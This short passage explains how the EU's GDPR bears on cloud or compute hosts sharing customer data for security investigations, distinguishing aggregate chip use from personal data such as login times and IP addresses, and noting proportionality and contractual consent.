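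The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, so it would usually not apply to a company's total chip use but would apply to an employee's login times or home IP address. Under the regulation, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate. A host would have a stronger case for sharing a few identifiers after an alarm than for continuously pooling every customer's records. Hosts could also ask customers to agree in their contracts to limited sharing during an investigation.
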